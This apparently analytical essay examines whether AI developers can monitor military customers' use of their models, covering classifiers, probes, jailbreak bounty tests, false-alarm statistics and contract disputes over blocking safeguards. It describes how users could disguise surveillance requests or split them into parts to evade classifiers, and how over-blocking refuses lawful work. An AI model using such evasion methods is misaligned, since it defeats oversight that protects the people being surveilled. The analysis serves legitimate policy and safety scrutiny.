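Suppose an analyst asked Claude Gov for the names of everyone who attended a protest, and the monitor gave the request a high score. Anthropic would not learn of the request, though an inspector could find the score later if the Pentagon had kept it and let her look.

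Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April in the parallel appeal, goes further, quoting the record as stating that once a partner deploys Claude for military operations, Anthropic "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity while it works. Anthropic lost that appeal, but the California court accepted the same account of its access.

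Anthropic gets most of its information before the military starts using a model, when it responds to feedback from tests that it neither runs nor supervises. After that, it depends on what its customers choose to tell it.

This weakens one of Anthropic's arguments. According to the brief, Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the usage restrictions had obstructed a military operation. That may well be true, but a company that can't see prompts can't see refusals either, so he would have known only of refusals that someone complained about.

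By contrast, thezvi wrote in early March that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests or flag them for later analysis, and that Anthropic's forward deployed engineers, who work alongside the customer, could monitor queries. He did not know whether the contract guaranteed the engineers this access or the Pentagon merely allowed it.

The sworn evidence before the court is more reliable on the classifiers. A classifier that could refuse an officer's request would have helped the government argue that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. Instead, the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door.

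thezvi may have been partly right about the engineers. In a declaration for the appeal, Michael listed ways that Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery, apparently including through engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could give such engineers access, and that they would be doing the Pentagon's work under its supervision. An engineer who helps a unit fix a badly worded prompt presumably sees that prompt. But this doesn't give Anthropic a record of the unit's other prompts, or any right to ask for one.

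### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of US operations against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. US Central Command was using Palantir's Maven system in the campaign. Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to generate and rank targets and to help match weapons to them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

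In an interview that Bloomberg published in June, Emily Chang asked Amodei whether Claude had played a role in the strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he answered (Manson and Chang, *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*). He did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played. He still said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because he thought the military had followed the principle that a human makes the final decision. Amnesty International USA quotes him as saying more firmly that "a human made that final call, not Claude".

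The Next Web objected that Amodei can't know whether the military obeyed the principle if he doesn't know how it used the model. That is correct, but he may have been making a reasonable guess. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organizations concluded that the missile was probably a US-made Tomahawk, and people plan and launch those. Even without seeing any log, he could assume that some officer had approved the strike, though he couldn't tell how carefully the officer had checked the target.

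Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people were working at once and planners had probably prepared part of the list before the war. But it explains why Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that emphasizes the risks of military AI, warned that human approval could become a "rubber stamp".

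To find out whether that happened in Minab, Anthropic would need to know whether Claude had suggested the site, what intelligence it used, and what an officer did to check the result. The Pentagon may have those records, and Palantir may have some of them. Anthropic could ask Palantir, but Michael had already cited one such question as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

So Anthropic, like the public, has to wait for the Pentagon's own investigation. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added a provision to its draft defense bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the findings, according to Amnesty International USA.

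### What OpenAI would need in order to verify compliance

On the day of the Minab strike, OpenAI published its claim that it could "independently verify" that the Pentagon respected the company's red lines. To do this on a classified network, OpenAI's staff would need access to the logs, the right clearances, a recognized need to know, and permission to report a violation to someone who could act on it.

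The only thing OpenAI has published about its access to logs is that it runs and updates classifiers. A company can run a classifier without reading what it flags, and the Claude Gov monitor shows that such software can work without the developer seeing any results. But a classifier's score is not enough to verify that a customer is following the limits. If a classifier flags a request to list every phone near a certain square, somebody has to read the request to find out whether the square is in Ohio during a protest or in Syria during a battle. OpenAI would also need to see some of the requests that its classifier missed to improve it, and on a classified network those requests are likely to be secret too.

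A developer's employee who has a security clearance may still not be allowed to read such a request. The clearance makes her eligible to see secrets, but she must also need the particular information for her work, and the government decides whether she does. The most sensitive programs also keep their own lists of approved people. An OpenAI engineer with a Top Secret clearance might help a logistics office while an intelligence unit down the hall uses the same model to search purchased location data. She would have no right to look at that unit's screens.

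A security clearance does not guarantee that a developer can see a customer's prompts. According to Anthropic, the Pentagon's security agency had granted Top Secret clearances to the company and its personnel, but the company still could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

OpenAI has not explained what it means for its cleared safety researchers to be "in the loop". In its February post, OpenAI writes that they will "help improve systems over time", which sounds more like product development than watching for violations.

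The company's engineers with security clearances could still be useful observers. One who sits with a unit may hear what its analysts do with the model's answers. But there will be few of these engineers, and the Pentagon decides where they sit. Their job is also to make the product useful to people they work with every day, and some will be reluctant to report those people.

If an engineer sees a search that crosses a red line and the details are classified, she can't describe them to a colleague who lacks the clearance or the need to know, even if that colleague decides whether OpenAI ends the contract. Telling a reporter could be a crime. She could go to the Pentagon's inspector general or to a congressional committee, and federal law protects defense contractors' employees who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or abuse of authority. But it isn't clear that the law would protect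 her for reporting a search that was lawful but broke the contract.

OpenAI has not published a procedure for its cleared staff to alert the people who would decide whether to end the contract. In its March 2 update, the company said the Pentagon planned to convene a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and the Pentagon's own policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected the group to discuss new capabilities, privacy and national security, so the group is unlikely to examine individual searches.

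OpenAI may well see more than Anthropic did, because whoever runs a classifier can usually see at least some of its output. But OpenAI's own statements are the only public evidence that it runs the classifiers and has cleared staff in place. No public evidence shows that those staff are allowed to read the Pentagon's logs or report what they find.

### Commercial customers who keep their requests private

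Developers also lose sight of how customers use their models in ordinary commercial settings, usually for privacy reasons. A hospital doesn't want patients' records stored on another company's servers, and a law firm has to protect its clients' secrets. Developers have accommodated such customers in several ways, which differ in what the developer can still see.

Even with zero data retention, a classifier can score the text as it passes through, so the developer can block a request or count how often a customer triggers a warning. The developer also keeps what it needs for billing, such as the account and the amount of text.

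Suppose a developer doesn't store requests, and a customer sends 100,000 of them over one weekend. The developer can see that usage jumped. But if a journalist calls on Monday and claims the customer was searching for the home addresses of political activists, the developer can't read the requests to check. If it stored requests for 30 days, as Anthropic now does for its strongest models, it could check the claim on Monday, but not if the journalist called two months later.

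When a developer sells through a partner's cloud, each company has part of the information. On Amazon Bedrock, only AWS can investigate a customer's account, but the developer probably knows more about how people misuse its model. The developer may be able to tell from its Bedrock income that use is growing, but not what customers are doing. Unless AWS finds a violation and tells the developer, the developer will probably learn of it from the press or not at all.

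Summaries that protect privacy can preserve much more. A language model can describe each exchange in a sentence, without names or other identifying details. A program then groups similar descriptions and discards groups that are too small, because a very rare request might identify the person who made it. The developer's staff read only the descriptions of the remaining groups.

A developer might learn from such a summary that one account had matched phone numbers with home addresses 100,000 times. The developer could not tell whether a delivery company was correcting its records or a police unit was listing protesters, because the summary leaves out the names that would distinguish the two. Discarding small groups could also hide the searches of three analysts if nobody else's were similar.

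A developer can ask the customer to explain a suspicious pattern, but it can't verify the answer without another source of information.

### How Microsoft learned what its customer was doing

In 2025, a Guardian report gave Microsoft information about how the Israeli military was using Azure. Microsoft had already investigated its work for Israel's military once, after employees and news reports raised concerns. For that investigation, the company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. On May 15, Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service. It acknowledged that it could not see the ministry's government cloud operations, which ran on contracts with other providers.

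The Guardian published its report on August 6, after investigating with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The report was far more specific than the earlier concerns. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*, the newspaper described a "customised and segregated area" of Azure for Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and a system that captured millions of mobile phone calls a day. Leaked documents reportedly referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to the unit.

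Microsoft opened its second review nine days later because the report contained "additional and precise allegations". In his September message to employees, Smith said the reviewers had used financial statements, internal documents, emails and other business records, and had not read the customer's files. These records supported parts of The Guardian's account, including that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

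Records like these show how much storage a customer uses and where, but not what the customer stores. Thousands of terabytes could be phone calls or satellite photographs. The Guardian's sources told it what the data was, and Smith thanked the newspaper, writing that some of its sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Microsoft presumably had many of the same records during its first review. According to SecurityWeek, an AP investigation had shown in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products rose steeply after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. But war increases demand for many ordinary services, so the rise alone didn't show what the products were used for, and the first review had concentrated on whether the technology helped to target or harm people. Microsoft could learn much more from the storage figures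 once somebody had said what the storage was for.

Microsoft reported no violation after the first review, although it had access to its own staff, emails and bills. Four months later, it announced evidence of one. If a developer with less access says it has seen no misuse on a classified network, that is only weak evidence that there was none.

Some people inside Microsoft may have known more than its leaders did. The company says its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was not told what kind of data the unit intended to store, according to The Decoder. Setting up a separate area for one customer usually takes engineers from both the provider and the customer, so Microsoft's engineers may have learned what it was for. OpenAI could have the same problem with its engineers at the Pentagon, where secrecy rules would also limit what they could pass on.

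Microsoft knew more about one part of its work for Israel. In the weeks after October 7, it gave the government emergency help with rescuing hostages, beyond its normal contracts. Microsoft says it approved some of the requests and denied others, so it must have known at least the stated purpose of each one. This resembles the arrangement that Michael accused Anthropic of wanting, in which the Pentagon would have to call the company for an exception. Such an arrangement gives a supplier good information, but only about uses that the customer asks it to approve.

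News accounts of the September decision went further than Microsoft did. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) said the company's review had "determined" that its products were helping carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians. Smith wrote only that the review had found evidence supporting elements of the reporting, and that Microsoft was disabling specified subscriptions to ensure compliance with its terms. A supplier can reasonably act on such evidence, because it is deciding whom to serve and doesn't have to prove a case in court. But the evidence falls well short of verification, and Microsoft might not have acted without The Guardian's sources.

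Cutting off the unit may not have ended the surveillance. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. If the data did move, Microsoft could no longer see even the storage figures that had helped confirm the story.

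In June 2026 Microsoft said its "factual findings remain the same" and announced stronger human rights checks, including more review before it signs contracts, according to Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry*. Before signing, Microsoft can ask why a military unit wants its own area of the cloud and decline the contract if the answer is unsatisfactory. But it still can't check the answer later without looking at the customer's files or hearing from someone who has seen them.

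## Whether a classifier can recognise a forbidden use

Even if a developer had access to everything its customers sent to its model and everything the model answered, it couldn't hire enough people to read millions of requests. It would need classifiers to pick out the ones that broke the rules. Anthropic has published tests in which classifiers do this well for instructions on making weapons. OpenAI needs classifiers that detect use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which is much harder because a permitted request and a forbidden one can use exactly the same words.

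### From a written rule to a score

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built its first classifiers of this kind. Anthropic started with a written set of rules, called a constitution, which lists forbidden content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals, and allowed content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the allowed list, a classifier tends to block too many harmless questions.

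The researchers generated most of the examples their classifier learned from. They had a language model without safety training write requests and answers for each category in the constitution. They had these translated and reworded so that the classifier would not depend on particular phrases. They also added harmless requests collected from contractors. Each example had a label, because the researchers knew which category it was meant to illustrate. They trained a language model on these examples until it could label new ones.

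The finished classifier gives each text a score for how likely it is to be forbidden. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system blocks anything that scores above it. Anthropic's output classifier updates its score with each word or part of a word, so the system can stop an answer halfway through. A lower threshold catches more forbidden texts but also blocks more harmless ones. The developer can avoid both errors only if every forbidden text scores higher than every harmless one, which rarely happens.

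### What Anthropic's tests measured

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had obtained all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. The researchers then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons. It refused more than 95% of a set of test attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals on Anthropic's consumer service by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing.

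Both drawbacks have since shrunk. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system. A probe that needs little computing checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses the same approach and traces it to a 2001 method for finding objects in pictures, in which a quick test discarded most of the image before a slower one ran. In December 2025, Anthropic ran its system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed.

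Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the earlier 0.38% to 0.05%. That probably overstates what the new design achieved, because Cunningham and colleagues also report 0.073% for a system of the older design. Either way, false alarms are rare. The 0.05% covers everything the system flagged, so the share of harmless requests it flagged can hardly be higher.

A classifier's misses are harder to measure because nobody knows how many forbidden requests get through in real traffic. Researchers instead count what paid attackers achieve. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness in the final system, and none got all eight test questions answered in substantial detail. Expert testers outside the bounty program had beaten an intermediate version with considerable effort and automated tools.

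Anthropic has since run similar tests for hacking. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short trial.

These results are strong for the content Anthropic tested. A working recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so a classifier can assess the recipe without information about who requested it.

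### When forbidden requests resemble ordinary work

Biology is already a harder case. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers sent most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model. They intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but more often for biologists. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" went to the weaker model.

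In August Anthropic rewrote the rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. These changes cut the diversions by about 85%, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that good and harmful uses are often difficult to tell apart. Scientists making a live vaccine, for instance, have to grow the germ it protects against. The company therefore blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, and calls this a safety margin.

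A developer can also reduce false alarms by changing the rule. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because it had started to let users look for software flaws. According to the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests, the safety margin also became wider because the model was better at hacking. False-alarm rates for two models are therefore hard to compare unless the developer also says what each classifier was meant to block.

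An intelligence unit would be in the same position as the biologists, because nearly all its lawful requests concern people, phones and movements. A classifier that detects surveillance would probably raise far more false alarms on those requests than on the public's questions about recipes and homework.

Anthropic's remedies for biology would be of little use with such a unit. A wide safety margin would block much of the work the Pentagon bought the model for. Switching to a weaker model makes sense when that model knows too little biology to be dangerous, but sorting phone records doesn't require the most capable model. Anthropic also gives vetted biologists and security professionals looser safeguards, because the same question can be useful from them and dangerous from an attacker. Vetting wouldn't help here, because the Pentagon would be the vetted customer and is also the one the red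 lines are supposed to restrain.

### One request in two contexts

Suppose an intelligence analyst gives a hosted model a file on 3,000 phones. The file identifies the phones only by serial number, to protect privacy, and shows how often each pair was in the same place last month. The analyst asks the model to find the groups, pick out the best-connected phone in each and write a one-page summary.

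In one case, the phones belong to people in a foreign city where a militia builds roadside bombs. US intelligence intercepted the data, and a commander wants to know who runs the workshops. Astral Codex Ten explains that American law allows surveillance of foreigners in their own countries, whether targeted or in bulk. OpenAI's red line covers only domestic surveillance, so this request is permitted.

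In the other case, the phones belong to people in Nebraska who have been meeting to oppose a new air base. The agency bought the data from a broker and wants to know who leads the campaign. This may well be lawful, but OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to rule out this kind of work.

The analyst's request and the model's answer are word for word the same in both cases, so a classifier that receives only this text will give both cases the same score. Whatever threshold the developer chooses, the classifier will flag both requests or neither.

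Even a classifier that knew whose phones they were couldn't always tell whether the use was forbidden. If the people in Nebraska were suspected of spying for a foreign government, the agency could ask the special court for permission to watch them, and its request to the model might then be lawful, targeted surveillance. Whether the use is forbidden also depends on what the agency does with the summary. It might use it to estimate how many people will come to a public hearing, or to open files on the campaign's leaders.

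Most real requests would contain more clues, such as street names, a language or the name of an operation. A classifier should catch an analyst who openly asks for a list of American protesters. But users can disguise their purpose or divide a task into parts.

The developer could ask for the missing facts, for example by requiring customers to state in each request whether it concerns Americans and what legal authority covers it. US agencies already require analysts to record a reason before some searches of intercepted communications. A classifier could flag statements that contradict the rest of the request, and an inspector could later use a false statement as evidence. But the classifier couldn't check whether a court had approved the search. AI models also have trouble with such claims. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, lists accepting unverifiable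 claims of authorization as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1.

The same difficulty affects the training examples. A language model asked to invent surveillance requests will probably write obvious ones, with words like "monitor" and "dissident". A classifier trained on those could do very well in a test on similar examples and still allow the Nebraska request, which contains none of those words. Better examples would have to include facts about the people in the file, and the classifier would need the same kind of facts when in use.

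For autonomous weapons, a classifier often can't detect how the model's answer will be used. If a drone sends the model a picture with a question about which vehicle is a rocket launcher, the request looks the same whether an officer reads the answer or a program passes it straight to a missile.

Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher giving his own views, raised a similar problem in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026). He imagined AI agents replacing the staff of the US tax agency. An agent ordered to audit someone might have no way to know that the person was chosen for their politics. A human employee may work it out after going home and reading the news.

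Barak still thought that OpenAI's safeguards could prevent mass surveillance. He argued that they needn't be perfect, because surveillance on that scale takes so much activity. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* objected that such surveillance might be "simply indistinguishable from innocuous use", since out of context it could look like ordinary data analysis. Barak agreed that preventing it would require different methods from those for biology and hacking. He was glad that OpenAI was not yet working with the intelligence agencies, where forbidden and permitted work might be harder to tell apart.

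The reader's objection seems right for a single request like the one about the 3,000 phones. Barak's argument about scale could still hold if the classifier had at least a small chance of recognizing each forbidden request.

### Why most alarms can be false

A classifier that recognises most forbidden requests can still produce mostly false alarms when such requests are rare. Suppose a customer sends 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are forbidden. The classifier catches 90% of the forbidden requests, so it raises 900 true alarms. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,000, which adds about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 8% of the alarms are real, even though the classifier judged 99.9% of all requests correctly.

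The result depends heavily on how often the customer breaks the rule and how closely its lawful work resembles forbidden work. In the table, the classifier always catches 90% of the forbidden requests.

| Forbidden requests in 10 million | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 900 | about 5,000 | 15% |
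| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 90,000 | about 9,900 | 90% |

The second row uses 0.05%, the share of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's weapons classifier flagged. The third row may be closer to an intelligence unit's experience, because so much of its lawful work looks like surveillance. The last row supports Barak, because a customer that breaks the rule on a huge scale sets off more true alarms than false ones, provided that the classifier recognizes the forbidden use.

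In the first example, a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need about 1,800 hours, roughly a working year. A large developer could easily afford that, but the reviewer would also need permission to read the requests and a way to find out what they were for. A blocking classifier would refuse about 11 lawful requests for every forbidden one it stopped, because it acts before anyone reviews the alarm.

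A second classifier could check the alarms from the first. If it kept 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, 810 true alarms and 500 false ones would remain, so about 62% would be real. A second check helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two such classifiers' scores matched each other, and that the probe and a classifier worked best together. But extra classifiers can't tell the two phone requests apart if all the classifiers receive the same text.

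### What an absence of alarms proves

If the classifier never flags a unit, the developer might want to tell the public that the unit respected the red lines.

How much the absence of an alarm proves depends on how likely an alarm would have been. Suppose the analyst makes 20 related requests about the people in Nebraska, and each has an independent 5% chance of setting off an alarm. The chance that none of them does is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 60 requests, it falls to about 5%.

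Suppose an inspector starts out thinking it equally likely that the unit is or isn't running this project. The chance that 20 requests raise no alarm is 36% if it is and 100% if it isn't, ignoring false alarms. After 20 requests without an alarm, she should therefore lower her estimate that the project exists from 50% to 0.36 divided by 1.36, or about 26%, which is still too high to clear the unit.

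The 20 chances may also not be independent. If the classifier treats every analysis of phone groups as ordinary intelligence work, it will pass all 20 requests for the same reason, and would pass 20,000 like them. She would then hear nothing whether or not the project existed, so she should still think it as likely to exist as not.

In practice, she may not know which kind of classifier she has. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that it has the 5% chance of catching each request and that it misreads the whole category. After 200 requests without an alarm, she should still put the chance of a project at about one in three. More requests without an alarm will barely lower that figure, because almost all of it comes from the possibility that the classifier misreads the category.

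Someone checking a classifier could submit forbidden requests and count how many it flags. If it flags all of 60 test requests, she could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of requests like those. She would learn much less about requests unlike the ones she tried, so paying people to find requests the classifier misses, as Anthropic does for weapons-related requests, is a better test than a fixed list.

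Barak wants AI companies to develop such evaluations for surveillance and to track its risks as carefully as they track those of bioweapons. OpenAI seems to have published no detection or false-alarm rates for the classifiers that enforce its red lines. Without these rates, outsiders can't tell whether a lack of alerts means that the Pentagon complied.

### Looking across many requests

A developer can learn more by looking at many requests together, because requests that mean little alone can reveal a project when combined.

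Suppose a unit normally sends 20,000 requests a month and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or about 20. One month, 400 of the requests are searches for a forbidden project, each with a 5% chance of being flagged. The developer should then expect about 40 flags. If false flags occurred independently, they alone would reach 40 less than once in 10,000 months. The developer could therefore notice the change even though the classifier missed 95% of the searches.

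But false alarms don't occur independently. If the unit spent that month looking for a kidnapped aid worker, its requests might also set off twice as many alarms as usual. The developer would know that the unit's work had changed, but somebody would have to find out why.

This kind of monitoring needs stored data. To count alarms, the developer must keep each request's time, account and score. To see that 400 searches concern the same group of people, it must also keep the text or some other record of whom each search was about. If several accounts share the work, it must be able to link them.

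How long the developer keeps its data also affects what it can detect. With 30 days of records, it could see a burst of searches in one month but might miss a project that made a few searches a week for a year. It could keep the daily counts for longer than the text of the requests, but a reviewer who noticed a slow rise in the counts could not read the older requests behind it.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that its existing safeguards for customers with zero data retention evaluated each interaction individually. Its planned system would send the company alerts without the text. Those alerts might reveal the jump from 20 alarms to 40 but would not show its cause.

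OpenAI's terms for business developers let it withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for certain models if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI can then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. But it must first notify the customer in writing, so a customer that was breaking the rules could stop before OpenAI began to keep records. Nothing public shows whether the Pentagon has agreed to a similar term.

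The timing of requests could help show whether a customer is using a model in an autonomous weapon. If a system sends pictures day and night, each a fraction of a second after the model's last answer, an officer is probably not considering each answer. But the system might be sorting pictures for an officer to review later. To distinguish the two uses, an inspector would need the weapon's records as well as the model's.

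Some patterns can be recognised only with information that isn't in the log. In Barak's tax agency example, a single audit looks normal, and the problem is that 10,000 audits are aimed mostly at one party's supporters. Noticing this requires knowing which party each person supports. The phone example requires knowing which serial numbers belong to Americans. A developer wouldn't normally have such information, and collecting it to protect Americans from surveillance would mean building a database on them.

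The agency, however, knows where it got its data. An inspector with access to its files could look for the broker's invoice and the order that started the project, which could contain information missing from the request to the model.

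## Whether a customer can demand that a blocking classifier be removed

Suppose slow attack drones are heading for an American air base, and a Pentagon program queries a hosted OpenAI model every few seconds to decide which interceptor should go after which drone. An officer watches and can stop the system, but nobody approves each shot. The Pentagon's lawyers consider this lawful because its directive on autonomous weapons is fairly lenient about defending a base. But OpenAI has publicly ruled out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and a classifier it trained to enforce this red line blocks the requests. The Pentagon tells OpenAI to remove the classifier.

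Both the customer and the developer could quote OpenAI's February post. It reproduces a contract clause that lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI also says in the post that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, but it doesn't quote the contract's wording on that point.

Some blocks would not put OpenAI in conflict with the Pentagon. If the March sentences on domestic surveillance are in force, a search of purchased data on Americans may breach the contract, and a classifier that blocks it only enforces what the Pentagon agreed to. thezvi thinks those sentences justify a safety stack built on OpenAI's own interpretation of them. A conflict arises when OpenAI wants to block a lawful use that the contract doesn't forbid, such as the defense of the air base.

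### Permission to use a system, or a promise that it will comply

The Pentagon would argue that it paid for every lawful use, so a supplier that installs a classifier to block one is taking back part of what it sold. Both sides in the Anthropic talks reportedly understood "all lawful purposes" this way, which is why they fought so hard over the exceptions.

OpenAI could reply that the contract lets the Pentagon use "the AI System", and that the capital letters suggest the contract defines this term somewhere. If the definition includes the safety stack, the Pentagon may use the filtered system for any lawful purpose, but OpenAI hasn't promised that the system will carry out every lawful request.

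For example, suppose a van rental agreement lets the customer drive on any public road, but the van has a limiter that holds it to 60 miles an hour. A customer on a highway where the speed limit is 70 can't claim a breach of contract, because he got the van he rented. He would have a case if the company had promised a van that could go 70, or if it had installed the limiter after he picked up the van.

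OpenAI says it will keep updating its classifiers, so it claims something like a right to add new ones after a customer has started work. If it added one in November that blocked work the Pentagon had been doing since spring, it would need a contract clause that clearly allowed the change.

The rest of the lawful-purposes sentence could support either side. It requires use to be consistent with "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI could call its safety stack one of those protocols. The Pentagon could answer that "well-established" refers to its own procedures, and that stopping the drones is an operational requirement.

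### How a contract lawyer would decide

A lawyer would first look in the full contract for a clause that ranks its parts. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the schedule of supplies and services ranks highest in standard federal purchases of commercial products. If the lawful-purposes clause is in the highest-ranking part and the safety stack is in a technical annex, the Pentagon should prevail if the two directly conflict. But OpenAI's deal grew out of a 2025 prototype agreement, a kind of contract exempt from most procurement rules, so the parties may have written their own ranking or none.

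The order of the sentences matters much less. Later clauses don't automatically override the opening permission, as Astral Codex Ten noted, nor does the opening permission automatically override them.

A judge would try to read the clauses so that both have an effect before finding that they conflict. Under OpenAI's reading, both do, because one clause governs what the Pentagon may attempt and the other governs how OpenAI may filter. Under the Pentagon's reading, OpenAI could still choose its methods and block unlawful requests, but it is hard to call that "full" discretion. Judges also tend to prefer a specific term to a general one, and a term about safeguards is more specific on this point than one about lawful purposes. If the signed contract contains the words "full discretion", OpenAI probably has the better argument.

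Even then, OpenAI would be expected under American contract law to use its discretion in good faith and not to deprive the customer of what it bargained for. OpenAI could defend a classifier that enforces a narrow red line it announced at the start, but it would have much more trouble defending one that stopped half of an office's intelligence analysis.

If the text remained unclear, a judge might interpret it against the party that drafted it. The Pentagon had been demanding the lawful-purposes wording from all its suppliers, so this rule could help OpenAI. But a company that sees an obvious contradiction in a government contract is supposed to ask about it before signing, and OpenAI negotiated this one in about two days.

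The Pentagon might do better to complain about the classifier's errors. A classifier for rare misuse can easily block ten lawful requests for each forbidden one. The standard federal terms for commercial products include a warranty, which is a promise that the product is fit for the purpose described in the contract. If OpenAI sold a system for intelligence analysis and the classifier kept blocking ordinary analysis by mistake, the Pentagon could claim a breach of warranty without disputing OpenAI's right to have red lines. The contract language that OpenAI published doesn't include a promised level of performance, but most of the contract is still secret.

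A customer that proves the classifier breaches its contract might still not get it removed. Courts usually award money for a broken contract and rarely order a company to change its software, and such cases can take years. Ending the contract and moving the work to Google would give the Pentagon more leverage than suing.

The government could act faster under the standard disputes clause in federal contracts, which requires a supplier to keep working and to comply with the contracting officer's decision while it appeals. If OpenAI's agreement has such a clause, the officer could order the classifier turned off, and OpenAI would have to comply before its appeal was decided. OpenAI would still control the classifier if it runs the safety stack as it says, but leaving the classifier on would be a separate breach.

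OpenAI says in its post that it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon violates the terms, "as with any contract". But under most federal contracts, only the government may terminate early, and a supplier who believes the government has broken the terms must file a claim and keep performing. OpenAI may have negotiated better terms, but even a right to terminate would be of little use here, because the Pentagon doesn't break a contract merely by asking for a change.

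### The reported assurance

OpenAI apparently expected to avoid this dispute. thezvi wrote in March that, according to several sources, the company believed it could deliver any safety stack it chose and the Pentagon would respect its refusals. In return, OpenAI was not to "tell DoW [the Department of War] what to do". He added that others were deeply skeptical that OpenAI would be allowed such refusals, or that the refusals could stop the Pentagon.

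This is an outsider's account of what a company believed its customer intended, so it is weak evidence of a binding promise. thezvi described the deal as resting mainly on mutual trust. He also couldn't reconcile Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI doesn't decide what the law allows with Altman's statement that it would refuse unconstitutional orders even if the Pentagon thought they were legal.

Astral Codex Ten cites Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, as suggesting that the company's technical safeguards may block some lawful uses. If he is right, the Pentagon let OpenAI impose through software much of what it had refused to grant Anthropic in writing. This is conceivable. Emil Michael objected loudly to suppliers who set policy, but an official may see a filter that occasionally declines a request as more like a product feature. However, Barak was giving a researcher's view, and OpenAI has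 not published a clause that confirms it.

The same article asks what would prevent the Pentagon from demanding looser safeguards later, as it did with Anthropic within months of awarding the company a contract. An assurance that officials will respect the classifier's blocks doesn't stop them from repeatedly pressing OpenAI to raise the threshold for blocking.

OpenAI's more recent language leaves room for such a compromise. In its July principles, the company said its role in national security decisions was to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

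### The document about "minimal refusal rates"

At some point the Pentagon wanted an explicit promise about refusals. Under the disputed version of the prototype contract that The Intercept obtained, OpenAI would test and refine models with "minimal refusal rates" for "national security problem sets".

OpenAI and the Pentagon both say this was a draft, although a government lawyer at first confirmed it as the signed contract. The document both sides signed on February 6 shows that OpenAI accepted an expanded version, but it doesn't show whether that version included the phrase.

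OpenAI's denial is broader than the Pentagon's. OpenAI's spokesman said the company had never agreed to such language. The Pentagon's spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase is in no "active" contract, which would also be true if the parties had signed it and later replaced it. OpenAI's version seems somewhat more likely, since the company would be foolish to issue a flat denial that the next batch of court-ordered documents could disprove. The government's lawyer has promised the correct document but given no date.

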